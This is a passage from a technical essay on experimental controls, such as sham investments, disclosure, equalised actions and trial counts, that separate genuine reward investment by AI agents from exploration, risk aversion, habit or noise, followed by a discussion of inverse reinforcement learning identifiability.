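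Suppose a copy assigns equal probability to the unknown arm giving 6 or 24. The expected reward is 15, or 7 after the fee, which is 3 less than the 10 the copy could otherwise earn now. If the arm gives 24, the copy can earn 16 instead of 10 in each later round. With one round left after this one, the information adds ½ × 6 = 3 to the copy's own expected reward. A copy that maximizes only its own reward would therefore not try the arm if its discount factor were below 1.

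But all ten copies can use the result, so the information is worth 30 to the group. A copy that values everyone's reward equally would try the arm with any discount factor above 0.1. An experimenter who assumed it valued only its own reward would mistake its generosity for extreme patience. Conversely, with many rounds left, a patient but selfish copy may look short-sighted because it takes the sure 10 and expects another copy to try the arm. The task thus combines information-seeking with a decision about which copy gives up reward for the others' benefit.

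Ilami and Heydari measured the group's total reward, with a discount factor of 0.95 per round. The total would be 1,283 if every copy always chose the safe arm and 2,053 if every copy always chose the unknown arm. The groups averaged 1,823 when copies couldn't see one another's choices and 2,031 when each could see everyone's. The average of 1,823 implies that about 70 per cent of choices, weighted by the discount, went to the unknown arm, so this small model was hardly reluctant to try it.

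We can't tell from these totals how many copies gave up reward to find out what the arm was worth. Once a copy knows that the arm gives 24, it sacrifices nothing by choosing "explore" again. Ilami and Heydari also found that copies moved towards the choices of those they could observe, so some may have been imitating others. The labels could also have contributed, because names strongly affected the models that Austin and colleagues tested.

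### When repetition looks like patience

A model that seldom leaves its current option is unlikely to give up reward for information. If it tries something different in only 3 per cent of rounds, curiosity can't explain a sacrifice it makes in most rounds. Information-seeking is therefore a weaker alternative to investment as an explanation when a model behaves as DeepSeek did in the two-planet game. It remains a serious alternative for a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept trying new candidates.

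Repetition is a stronger rival explanation than it looks, because a long run of sacrifices may amount to a single decision. Suppose a model makes the sacrifice ten times in a row. An investor that sacrifices in 95 per cent of trials would produce this run with a probability of 0.60. If the rival explanation is an independent coin toss on each trial, the probability is about 0.001, so the run is about 600 times as likely under investment as under coin tossing.

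Now suppose the rival is a model that picks its first option by a coin toss and then repeats its previous choice 97 per cent of the time. It makes ten sacrifices in a row with a probability of 0.5 × 0.97⁹, or 0.38. If investment and repetition seemed equally likely beforehand, ten sacrifices would raise the probability of investment only to 61 per cent. If the model instead always starts with the first option listed, and that option is the sacrifice, the probability of ten sacrifices under repetition rises to 0.76, and seeing them would count slightly against investment.

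### Stated preferences and what lies behind them

An experimenter can avoid exploration by describing both rewards in full and asking the model which it prefers. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* takes this approach and also examines the internals of the model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Some prompts offered a short-term and a long-term aim without amounts, such as products that could ship this quarter or technologies that would matter in 20 years. Others offered investments, such as $20,000 in six months or $500,000 in ten years, sometimes with a date by which the investment had to bring a benefit.

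The researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise the short-term and long-term options from the model's internal activity, and one at layer 26 of 36 was right 99.2 per cent of the time. This shows only that the information is present, so they also copied activity from one prompt into another to see which parts changed the answer. Together, the methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, with an especially strong effect at layer 24. These layers make up about half the network and also carry information about how reliable a chain of reasoning is, so the researchers had not found a part devoted to patience.

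The researchers then steered the model by adding a vector, derived from short-term and long-term answers, to its internal activity. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. Steering in the opposite direction favoured short-term answers. In open-ended replies, steering shifted the model's advice between immediate problems and long-range strategy. Stronger steering made the text worse. Steering had less effect at layer 26, where the classifier had been most accurate.

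The vector may represent something other than a preference for later reward. It comes from pairs such as firefighting versus culture-building, in which choosing the long-term option doesn't require the model to give up anything now. The paper acknowledges that the vector may capture features that only correlate with time. The steering tests used 20 forced choices and 13 open-ended questions, so they don't show that a steered model would give up reward it could otherwise earn.

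The model's stated choices were not always coherent either. With a deadline between one and five years away, only the $20,000 could pay out in time, yet the model chose the ten-year investment in about half the cases. Its answer depended mainly on the order of the options. Among 29 other models, the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and a few others chose the timely investment in 95 to 100 per cent of cases, though some smaller Claude models did so by following a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

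Even a coherent answer may not predict how a model acts. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92 per cent of their written reasoning. How strongly they stated their intention to explore did not correlate with how new or rare their next choices were, and correlated only weakly with how much more of the search space those choices covered. Letting a model reason first made it stay closer to what it had already tried.

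A model may also recognise a test and answer from what it has read about that test. Karim and Keon guarded against this by scrambling the amino acid names in their protein data, but a well-known money questionnaire or a standard two-armed bandit has no such protection.

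## Experimental controls that separate the explanations

An experimenter can rule out exploration by leaving the agent nothing to find out. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that starts with a complete and correct model of its world. The world is a chain of states with two actions in each. One action gives a reward of 4 immediately and returns the agent to the start. The other gives nothing until the agent has taken it six times in a row, then gives 1,000. Because the agent already knows the chain and nothing in it happens by chance, waiting cannot teach the agent anything or reduce its risk. Waiting also doesn't give it more actions to choose from.

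With a discount factor of 0.4 or less, the agent took the reward of 4 at every step. With 0.6 or more, it always waited for the 1,000 and earned 33,000 over 200 steps instead of 792. With 0.5, it switched erratically between the two. An exact planner would wait at 0.5, because waiting becomes worthwhile at about 0.36 or 0.44, depending on whether the 1,000 counts as five or six steps away. The agent estimated values by sampling possible futures, and Lamont and colleagues think errors in these estimates caused the erratic choices. Giving an agent complete knowledge therefore rules out exploration as an explanation for its choices, but doesn't rule out noise in its value estimates.

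In another run, the agent discounted hyperbolically. At every step it planned to take the reward of 4 once more and then start waiting, so it never waited. An experimenter who asked about its plans would have thought it patient, so a test has to measure what the agent does.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar problem for a trained neural network. In 200 box-pushing puzzles, one box is next to its target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the puzzle unsolvable. The network's input shows the whole puzzle, so there is no hidden layout to discover, but solving the puzzle requires looking ahead only to its end.

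### A test that needs controls

Most agents have neither a correct model of the test nor a known discount factor, so the experimenter has to design the test to rule out the rival explanations. Suppose an agent can spend a coin or plant it.

- Spending gives 0 or 4 points immediately, with equal chance, for an average of 2.
- Planting gives a certain 1.5 points immediately, and the tree adds 2 points two steps later.

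In the first version of the test, the agent doesn't know these payoffs. Planting also takes it into a garden, where it has eight available actions at each of the next two steps. Spending takes it into a corridor, where it has only one action at each step. None of these later actions affects its reward.

Planting gives up 0.5 points on average. A risk-neutral agent that knew the payoffs would plant if 2γ² were greater than 0.5, which means a discount factor γ above 0.5. But an agent that gives no weight to the tree's 2 points might also plant because it chooses partly at random, is exploring to learn what planting does, prefers a certain payment to a risky one, or receives an entropy bonus in the garden.

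### Making information worthless

The experimenter can begin by disclosing every payoff and probability. An agent that can't read can instead practise until its value estimates stop changing. An agent that seeks information only to use it then has nothing useful to learn by planting. Disclosure also removes ambiguity aversion, but it leaves random choice, the entropy of the garden, the known risk of spending, and any doubt the agent has about what the experimenter told it.

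Disclosure works only if the agent uses what it reads, which the experimenter can check much as *EconEvals* does with its stated interest rate. In the planting test, the experimenter could tell the agent in some trials to maximise its points over all the steps, and in others to maximise only its immediate points. Unless the agent plants in the first case and spends in the second, its choices without instructions reveal little about its patience.

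One check is to swap the payoffs of the two options and see whether the agent's choice changes too. This is better than asking the agent to repeat the payoffs, because a model can restate its task correctly and still not act on it. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave language models a new task but left the rest of the context unchanged. One model correctly restated that two phones belonged in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer, which was the recorded action for the old task.

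The experimenter can also show the agent, after either choice, what both options would have produced, including the yield of the tree. The agent then learns the same amount whether it plants or spends, even if it doubted the disclosure. An agent with a bonus for visiting new places might still plant, because it can reach the garden only by planting.

A third way to make information useless is to erase what the agent learns. The experimenter tells the agent beforehand that its memory of the choice will disappear, and has the tree deliver its reward automatically so that the agent doesn't have to remember it. For a language model, this could mean starting the later steps in a new context. The warning is essential because an agent that didn't expect the erasure would choose exactly as before.

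Erasure does not remove a taste for information itself. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, people could pay to learn a lottery's result early, even though they could not use it. They chose the informative option in 44 per cent of trials and gave up 2.9 per cent of their available winnings. They chose it less often as the price rose, so even a taste for useless information can respond sensibly to price. Giving the agent the information for free is a better control for this motive because the agent then has no need to sacrifice reward to get it.

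### Equal actions and equal risk

The experimenter removes the garden's attraction by giving both options the same number of later steps and the same number of actions at each step. For a maximum-entropy agent with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the garden's entropy is worth about 2.05 points, roughly four times the 0.5 points the agent gives up by planting. This advantage disappears if spending also leads to an identical garden.

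Experimenters should also keep the number of later choices the same across the conditions they compare, because people choose more noisily when more choices remain. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, pooled data from 1,392 people who had played the Horizon Task. Neural networks that were not given the player's identity predicted about 81 per cent of first free choices when players had one choice left, but only 73 per cent when they had six. The gap was present in people's first game, and it remained when the networks were given the player's identity. An experimenter who compared a long game with a short one could mistake the extra noise for investment.

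Once the later actions are equal, the experimenter can score only the agent's most probable action, which removes ordinary noise. If the experimenter does this before equalizing the later actions, a maximum-entropy agent's slight preference for the garden can count as a sacrifice on every trial.

Scoring only the most probable action also discards useful evidence. An agent that plants with probability 0.45 scores 0 and one that plants with probability 0.55 scores 1, although they hardly differ. For similar reasons, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering a language model's temperature to reduce noise. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of being right varies evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Setting the temperature to 0 triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Miller recommends reading the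 probabilities directly if the model answers without reasoning first, and otherwise averaging several answers. In the planting test, it makes sense to record both the probability of planting and the most probable action.

The experimenter then removes the risk by making spending pay a guaranteed 2. Any myopic agent that wants more reward rather than less will prefer 2 to 1.5, however much it dislikes risk. The payment from the tree and any other later income should also be guaranteed, or the agent might plant as a precaution.

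The experimenter can find out how much of the original behaviour came from risk aversion by bringing the risk back in stages while keeping the average at 2. A myopic agent with square-root utility values a gamble between 1 and 3 as much as a certain 1.87, so it spends. It values a gamble between 0 and 4 as much as a certain 1, so it plants. But an agent can dislike risk and still care about the tree, so a change in behaviour as the spread grows does not rule out investment.

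### The sham investment

The controls so far rule out only the explanations that the experimenter has thought of. An agent might also plant because it likes the word "plant", always picks the option listed first, or repeats whatever it did last time. A sham investment controls for all of these by keeping everything about planting except its effect on later reward. The agent still gives up 0.5 points and goes to the same kind of garden, but the 2 points now arrive two steps later whichever option it chooses. Once the experimenter tells the agent this, only an agent that was planting for the later reward should stop.

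Psychologists use a similar procedure called contingency degradation. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a typical experiment, in which an animal learns to press a lever for food and then gets the same food whether it presses or not. It presses less, which suggests that it had been pressing for the sake of the food. The experimenter has to keep giving the food, because an animal that stopped getting it might press less out of discouragement or because the setting had changed. For the same reason, the sham investment should keep the later 2 points.

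Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used a stronger version of this procedure in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. During training, pressing a key brought a reward 60 per cent of the time and not pressing brought none. In the test, pressing still brought a reward 60 per cent of the time, but not pressing brought one 90 per cent of the time. In the first of their three experiments, the response rate for the two cues tested on the final day fell from about 90 per cent to between 36 and 38 per cent. The people who kept pressing tended to believe, falsely, that pressing still caused the reward, so they were pressing to get it. After a sham trial, an experimenter should therefore ask the agent whether it would have received the 2 points if it had chosen differently.

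Pressing was free, so people would still have had good reason to press if it had merely become less useful. Molinero and colleagues therefore needed to make it harmful. Planting, by contrast, gives up 0.5 points, so an agent that understands the sham has reason to stop as soon as planting no longer affects the later payment.

The sham condition can also fail to identify an agent that plants for the later reward. *Predictive representations* (2024) discusses learners that store a prediction of where each action leads and combine it with the current rewards. Such a learner adapts at once if the experimenter changes the tree's reward, but if the experimenter changes which actions lead to the reward, it keeps using its old prediction until it has experienced the new arrangement. It might therefore keep planting in the sham condition even though it had planted for the later reward. The experimenter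 can guard against this by letting the agent practise in the sham condition and testing its response to a change in the tree's reward.

### The size and timing of the later payoff

An agent that plants for the later reward should plant more readily when the tree's reward is larger and less readily when it takes longer to arrive. If planting brings a guaranteed loss of 0.5 now, a risk-neutral agent should plant when its discount factor γ is above the following values.

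| Tree pays | After | Plant if γ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 steps | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 steps | 0.71 |
| 2 | 4 steps | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 2 steps | no possible value |

The last row tests for an agent that plants whenever the experimenter promises it a later reward. Planting gains 0.4 but gives up 0.5, so even a perfectly patient agent should not plant. When the experimenter changes the delay, only the step at which the tree gives its reward should change, and the number of later steps and actions should stay the same.

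*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered language models a choice between money today and a larger amount later, with different amounts and delays. For most of the models, including several reasoning models, the fitted probability of waiting did not vary in the regular way that discounting predicts. A model that often picks the later payment may therefore not be weighing the amounts or the delay.

An agent can also pass or fail a test depending on when the experimenter runs it. One agent that Lamont and colleagues tested gave more weight to distant rewards as it grew older. It took the immediate reward of 4 for about 100 steps, then began to collect the delayed reward of 1,000 occasionally, and finally always waited for it.

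A large experiment in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) shows why controls are needed even when an agent knows the payoffs. Eight language models could claim a reward of 1 at any of 20 steps or wait until the end for a reward of 2. Overall, they waited 82.4 per cent of the time. The models had little to discover, but claiming ended the episode, so only waiting kept later actions available. The reward and the delay were also fixed, and the two replies were "I wait" and "I eat the marshmallow", which a model could easily recognise from the marshmallow test. A model that had got used to answering "I wait" would have produced the same result. A sham version would deliver the 2 at the end even if the agent had already claimed the 1, so an agent waiting only for the 2 would claim the 1 as well.

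The final control moves the tree's reward into the next episode. An agent that cares only about the current episode should stop planting, while one that also values later episodes may continue. This works only if the experimenter knows how far back in time training assigned credit for rewards, and does not update the agent during the test.

An agent that reasons about its predecessors might also keep planting, even with context swapping. A simpler precaution is to run the test in a first episode and tell the agent that nobody came before it. The agent then can't expect a tree from a predecessor, but it still has a reason to plant if it values the next episode.

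### Predictions for each explanation

The table shows how the rate of planting should change when the experimenter adds one control to the original test, assuming only one explanation applies. "Useful information" means information the agent wants in order to earn more later, and "curiosity" means wanting information or novelty for its own sake.

| Control | Random choice | Later entropy | Useful information | Curiosity | Risk aversion | Habit | Investment |
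|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose all payoffs | same | same | falls | may fall | same | same | same |
| Show both outcomes after either choice | same | same | falls | may fall | same | same | same |
| Erase what the agent learns, with warning | same | same | falls | same | same | same | same |
| Equalise later actions, then score the most probable action | falls | falls | same | same | same | same | same |
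| Match the variances | same | same | same | same | falls | same | same |
| Widen the spread of the payoff from spending | same | same | same | same | rises | same | same |
| Sham investment | same | same | same | same | same | same | falls |
| Halve the later payoff or double its delay | same | same | same | same | same | same | falls |
| Move the later payoff past the episode | same | same | same | same | same | same | falls, unless the agent values later episodes |

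The sham investment is the most informative single control, but it works best once the others are in place. If the garden's entropy alone makes an agent plant on every trial, a real link to later reward cannot raise the planting rate, so the rate will be the same in the real and sham conditions. A carelessly designed sham might also change what the agent can learn or how much risk it faces.

Four results together are enough to call planting an investment:

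1. The agent knows the payoffs, learns the same from either choice, and has equal later actions and equal risk, yet it plants more often than in the sham condition.
2. It understands that its choice makes no difference to the later payment in the sham condition.
3. It plants more often when the tree pays more, and less often when the payment takes longer.
4. The difference between the real and sham conditions is too large to be chance, given the number of independent trials.

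Disclosing the payoffs ensures that the agent knows it is giving up reward, and the comparison with the sham shows that its choice depends on the later payment. The other controls ensure that the payment comes from a change in the world. To conclude that the agent cares about more than the current episode, the experimenter also needs to see it plant the tree in a first episode when the tree pays only in the next.

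### An invented example

The following invented numbers show how often three agents plant. Controls are added cumulatively down to the fourth row, which is the fully controlled test. Each later row changes one thing in that test.

| Condition | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 80% | 78% | 79% |
| Payoffs disclosed, both outcomes shown | 79% | 45% | 78% |
| Later actions also equal | 80% | 44% | 49% |
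| Variances also matched | 79% | 15% | 30% |
| Sham investment | 14% | 15% | 15% |
| Later payoff halved | 52% | 15% | 22% |
| Later payoff in the next episode | 15% | 14% | 29% |

In the original test, the agents look the same. The rate at which Agent B gives up reward drops by 33 percentage points when it has nothing left to learn, and by another 29 when spending becomes safe. The remaining 15 per cent is the same in the sham condition, so it is noise or habit. B therefore gave up reward in most of the original trials, but never as an investment.

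Agent A's planting rate hardly changes until the sham, when it drops from 79 to 14 per cent. The agent plants less when the tree yields less reward, and stops when the reward moves to the next episode. It therefore gives up immediate reward for later reward only within the same episode.

Agent C's original planting rate came largely from the entropy of the garden and from risk aversion. But with every control in place, C still plants twice as often as in the sham condition, and its rate stays almost the same when the payment moves to the next episode. If this difference is real, C is more worrying than A, although A makes far more sacrifices in the controlled test. Scoring only the most probable action would have hidden the difference, because C usually spends.

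### How many trials

C's result depends on the difference between 30 and 15 per cent. *Statistical primer* gives a standard formula for the number of independent trials needed in each condition to compare two proportions, p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level,

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

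This gives about 121 trials in each condition to distinguish 30 from 15 per cent. Detecting C's smaller drop, from 30 to 22 per cent when the later payoff is halved, would take about 470 trials in each condition. Detecting A's drop from 79 to 14 per cent would take about eight.

Testing many controls raises the chance of at least one false alarm. With eight independent comparisons at the 5 per cent level, that chance is 34 per cent. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) describes the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For eight comparisons, the correction raises the number of trials needed from 121 to about 197.

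### Why one trained model is not enough

These figures assume independent trials, but repeated trials of one trained model are not independent evidence about the training procedure. Training starts from random numbers set by a seed, and a different seed can produce an agent that behaves differently. A thousand trials can measure one model's behaviour precisely without showing whether the same training would produce that behaviour again.

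Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models on puzzles in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. When switching had been rare in the models' earlier training, 138 of 210 reinforcement-learning runs learned to switch on none of the nine rules in the test, 53 learned to switch on all nine, and 19 learned to switch on some. An experimenter who studied only one run from either of the two large groups would have drawn a confident and possibly wrong conclusion about the method.

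Training runs that all perform well in training can still differ elsewhere. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), the error rates of six training runs of a speech recogniser differed by 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those in training, but by 8.57 points on a different collection. A reward-sacrifice test is usually unlike the tasks an agent trained on, so its results could also vary widely between runs.

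*GYROval* (2026) warns against pooling repeated measurements as if they were independent and gives a formula for how much such pooling exaggerates the evidence. If each run has m trials, and ρ is the correlation between trials of the same run, the number of trials has to be divided by

1 + ρ(m − 1)

For example, ten runs of 100 trials each with ρ = 0.3 give about as much information as 33 independent trials. If the agent always plants in some runs and never plants in the others, ρ is 1 and the 1,000 trials give only as much information as ten independent trials.

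Testing every run in both the real and the sham condition is more efficient, because the comparison removes differences in how often the runs plant overall. If the average difference between conditions is 15 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 20 points across runs, about 16 training runs with 100 trials in each condition would be enough by Miller's formula for paired comparisons.

A handful of runs can easily give a misleading result. Colas and colleagues compared two algorithms on a simulated running task, using five random seeds for each, and found a significant difference (p = 0.031) even though the algorithms performed equally well. The number of runs needed depends on how much the behaviour varies between runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), accuracy varied so much that detecting even the largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, would have taken about 11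 runs per condition, but the model reasoned in the same language in all three runs. A small pilot study can show how much planting varies.

Someone testing a released commercial model usually can't retrain it. They can still learn how that model behaves by running many trials with different wordings and settings, since repeated answers to one prompt are not independent. Without retraining, though, they can't show that the developer's training method reliably produces models that give up reward now for more later.

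### Habits learned in uncertain worlds

The main objection to the information controls is that an agent trained in uncertain worlds may still explore out of habit, even when disclosure, free information or erasure has removed its reason to explore.

Language models sometimes keep seeking information that they judge useless. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave models a search tool that had stopped returning anything relevant. The seven models whose judgments they recorded called the results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time, yet most of them seldom stopped searching as a result. After five useless results in a row, Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped searching and answered on only one of 284 questions. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right.

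Explaining the situation did not reliably help. When the prompt stated how many steps were left, the smaller models searched until the deadline and then answered. When it stated a price for each search or a rule for when to stop, their stopping depended on the evidence only partly or not at all. An agent might therefore still plant even if it understands that planting will teach it nothing.

The sham investment deals with much of the objection because the habit is present in both conditions. An agent that plants out of habit in 60 per cent of trials should do so whether or not the tree's reward depends on planting. If it also cares about the reward, it might plant in 90 per cent of real trials and 60 per cent of sham trials. Only the 30-point difference is evidence of investment. A very strong habit can still hide investment, since an agent that plants in 98 per cent of sham trials can hardly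 plant more often in real ones.

A habit can also depend on timing. A model trained over several attempts may have learned to treat early rounds as practice, so the real and sham choices should come at the same point in the test. Zhang, Wan and their co-authors made a similar comparison, checking whether models were more likely to stop after an unbroken run of useless results than at the same step after a more mixed history. A model whose stopping depended only on the step number would be equally likely to stop in both cases.

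Practice should strengthen a habit, so experimenters can also test for habit by varying the amount of practice. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes such a test on an artificial agent. The agent first learned to press a lever that gave a reward of 1 half the time, in preference to an option that always gave 0.1. Training lasted between 100 and 2,000 trials. The lever then stopped giving rewards, and after 750 more trials the researchers measured how often the agent still pressed it. Molinero and colleagues made the same comparison in people and found that practising a response four times as much did not make it more persistent. In the planting test, if agents with more experience of uncertain worlds plant more in the sham condition, habit is the likely cause.

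### Retraining in known worlds

The experimenter can also try to train the habit away:

1. Continue training the agent in worlds where it knows every payoff and where taking the lower-paying option never brings anything later.
2. Check in new worlds of the same kind that it has stopped taking the lower-paying option.
3. Repeat the planting test in both its real and sham forms.

If the agent still plants more in the real condition, a leftover habit of exploring is an unlikely cause. Some evidence suggests that retraining can change such habits. Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that agents trained to learn within a task often failed to adapt to unfamiliar tasks, but could adapt if training continued to update all their components on the new tasks.

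The check in step 2 is necessary because retraining can teach only behavior that the agent sometimes tries. In the puzzle experiment by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, training compared groups of attempts at the same problem. A run had a 50% chance of learning to switch tools when about 35 groups were expected to contain a successful switch. When switching was very rare at first, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made it even rarer. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it.

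The same could happen to an agent that almost always explores. If it takes the higher-reward option only once in a thousand attempts, about 1.6 per cent of 16-attempt groups will contain at least one such choice, so it would take about 2,200 groups to expect 35 that do. The threshold varies between training methods, but an experimenter who stopped after 200 groups might find the agent still exploring and mistake this habit for a stable preference.

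The result is harder to interpret if the agent stops planting. Retraining may have removed the habit, or it may have taught a real investor always to take the larger immediate reward. Liu and colleagues found that models generally became more likely to repeat an old action under a new task as fine-tuning went on, so retraining can replace one habit with another. One safeguard is to train a second agent to invest in worlds with known rewards, then put it through the same retraining. If that agent stops planting too, the retraining has destroyed the behaviour the test was meant to detect.

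Neither control rules out a habit that depends on the later payoff itself. An agent may have learned to give up a little whenever its instructions describe a larger reward later, or a language model may be imitating a prudent saver. Such an agent would stop planting in the sham condition and respond correctly to the size and delay of the payment. It would also meet the definition of investment, because it chooses based on the predicted effect on later reward. But it might not do the same in a situation that looks nothing like an offer of less now for more later. The experimenter can test this by hiding the same trade in different tasks, such as leaving a paid job unfinished to repair a machine that will be needed later, and adding a sham version of each task.

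## Inferring the motive by fitting rival models to the choices

An experimenter who has only a record of an agent's choices and can't run further controls can model each possible motive and see which model fits the choices best. Inverse reinforcement learning takes this approach by looking for a reward that would explain the agent's behaviour. It is called "inverse" because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour. Here "reward" means whatever the agent is maximising (called utility in the first section), not the points the experimenter hands out.

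Economists developed similar methods under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields. A typical method works as follows:

1. Propose a reward and a set of beliefs about how actions change the world. The discount factor may also be estimated, but researchers often just assume a value.
2. Calculate how likely an agent with those properties would be to choose each action, usually with the softmax formula.
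3. Multiply the probabilities of the choices the agent actually made. The product is the likelihood.
4. Adjust the proposal and repeat until the likelihood stops rising.

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn which routes travellers prefer, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Any reward function that leads to good routes is enough for recommending them, but explaining why an agent gave up reward requires finding the agent's actual reward function, which is much harder.

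### One planting rate, many agents

Consider a shorter version of the planting test. Spending leads to a corridor worth nothing, and planting leads to a garden that pays one step later, after which the episode ends. Let D be the immediate value of planting minus that of spending, and let V be the value of the garden. A softmax agent with temperature α then has

ln [P(plant) / P(spend)] = (D + γV) / α

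Suppose the agent plants in 76 per cent of trials, so that the left side is 1.16. All the agents below would do this.

| Agent | D | V | γ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient investor | −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Less patient investor with more to gain | −0.5 | 2.16 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Noisier investor with larger stakes | −1 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Investor who expects the garden to pay only half the time | −0.5 | 2.4 if it pays | 0.9 | 0.5 |
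| Myopic agent that likes planting | 0.58 | any | 0 | 0.5 |

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes that an observer can't detect a rescaling of the reward if the noise changes with it, and the third agent shows why. The review also warns that a learned reward can absorb beliefs the observer has left out. For example, an observer who ignored the fourth agent's doubts would conclude that it valued the garden at 1.2 instead of 2.4.

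Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the whole set of possible rewards for agents whose objective includes future entropy. If such an agent follows the policy π, then for any function v that assigns a value to each state,

r(s,a) = α ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

is a reward that produces exactly this policy. With ten states and two actions in each, there are 20 rewards to find. The policy supplies only ten independent numbers, so the other ten are free.

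The simplest case sets v to zero everywhere. As *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out, the logarithm of the policy is then itself a reward that explains the policy. In the planting example, planting is then worth −0.14 and spending −0.72, and neither has any future value. Cao and colleagues note that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning implicitly make this choice and so treat the agent as myopic. Such a method would attribute any sacrifice to a liking for the sacrifice itself.

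*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the ambiguity as a "potential", an amount attached to each state that the observer can move between present and future reward. If the observer subtracts 1.2 from the garden's reward and adds the discounted value of that amount, 1.08, to the reward for planting, the model describes an agent that likes planting instead of a patient investor, but the predicted choices stay the same.

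Even the source of the randomness is ambiguous. Economists usually assume that an agent always takes its favourite option but has passing tastes that the observer can't see. Rawat and Rust show that, for a standard distribution of such tastes, this agent has the same choice probabilities and values as a maximum-entropy agent. Both would give up reward to reach a garden with eight otherwise worthless actions. The maximum-entropy agent would do so because it values the entropy, and the agent with passing tastes because it expects to like one of the eight when it gets there.

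### When a second set of choices settles it

Cao and colleagues prove that a second set of choices can remove most of the ambiguity about the reward. If an observer sees optimal behaviour for the same reward under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, they can determine the reward up to a constant. The observer must already know both discount factors, the amount of noise and how actions change the state.

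In the planting example, suppose the observer knows that α is 0.5 and sees the agent plant 76 per cent of the time when γ is 0.9 and 55 per cent of the time when γ is 0.5. These rates give D + 0.9V = 0.58 and D + 0.5V = 0.10. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.4V = 0.48, so V = 1.2 and D = −0.5. A myopic agent that liked planting would have planted equally often at both values of γ.

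The two cases have to differ enough to keep small errors from distorting the estimate of V. If the discount factors were 0.90 and 0.89, an error of 0.01 in the difference between the two sums would change the estimate by 1. The theorem also requires the agent's actions to have sufficiently varied effects, so two slightly different environments may not be enough.

The discount-factor version is hard to use on a trained model, because the model's discount factor is what the experimenter wants to find out. The environment version, such as the sham investment, is more practical. When the later payment arrives whatever the agent does, the patient investor plants only 27 per cent of the time, which gives D = −0.5. Comparing this with the real condition gives γV = 1.08, but does not separate γ from V.

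The experimenter can separate them by varying each payoff in turn. If the agent values points in proportion to their number, adding 0.25 to the immediate payment for planting raises the log odds of planting by 0.50, and adding 0.25 to the garden's payment raises them by 0.45. The ratio of the two effects is the discount factor, 0.9, because the noise and any fixed liking for planting cancel out. But the two changes produce planting rates of 84.0 and 83.3 per cent, so it would take a great many trials to tell a discount factor of 0.9 from 1. Telling either from 0 is easy, because a myopic agent would not respond to the garden's payment.

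Cao and colleagues also consider tasks with a fixed end. If the reward stays the same throughout, an observer who knows the final payoff can infer that reward up to a constant from how behaviour changes as the end approaches. This works only if the agent can reach every state and its possible routes are varied enough.

### Unknown and unusual discounting

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, dropped the assumption that the discount factors are known. They studied agents that share one reward but have different horizons, and searched combinations of discount factors in steps of 0.01. In each of three small test problems with three agents, only the true combination could reproduce the agents' behaviour.

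With two agents in the simplest problem, every pair of discount factors tested had a reward that fitted the agents' behaviour perfectly. About 40 per cent of these rewards did badly on new tasks, so a perfect fit to two agents can give the wrong horizons and the wrong reward.

The method still assumes that every agent has the same reward and that the observer knows the noise and how actions change the state. Carlsmith's proposal to train models on episodes of different lengths could supply a suitable group of agents, but the training might also change what the models value. The exact result also requires a precise record of each agent's policy. Yao and colleagues' practical algorithm matches behaviour only approximately, so more combinations remain possible.

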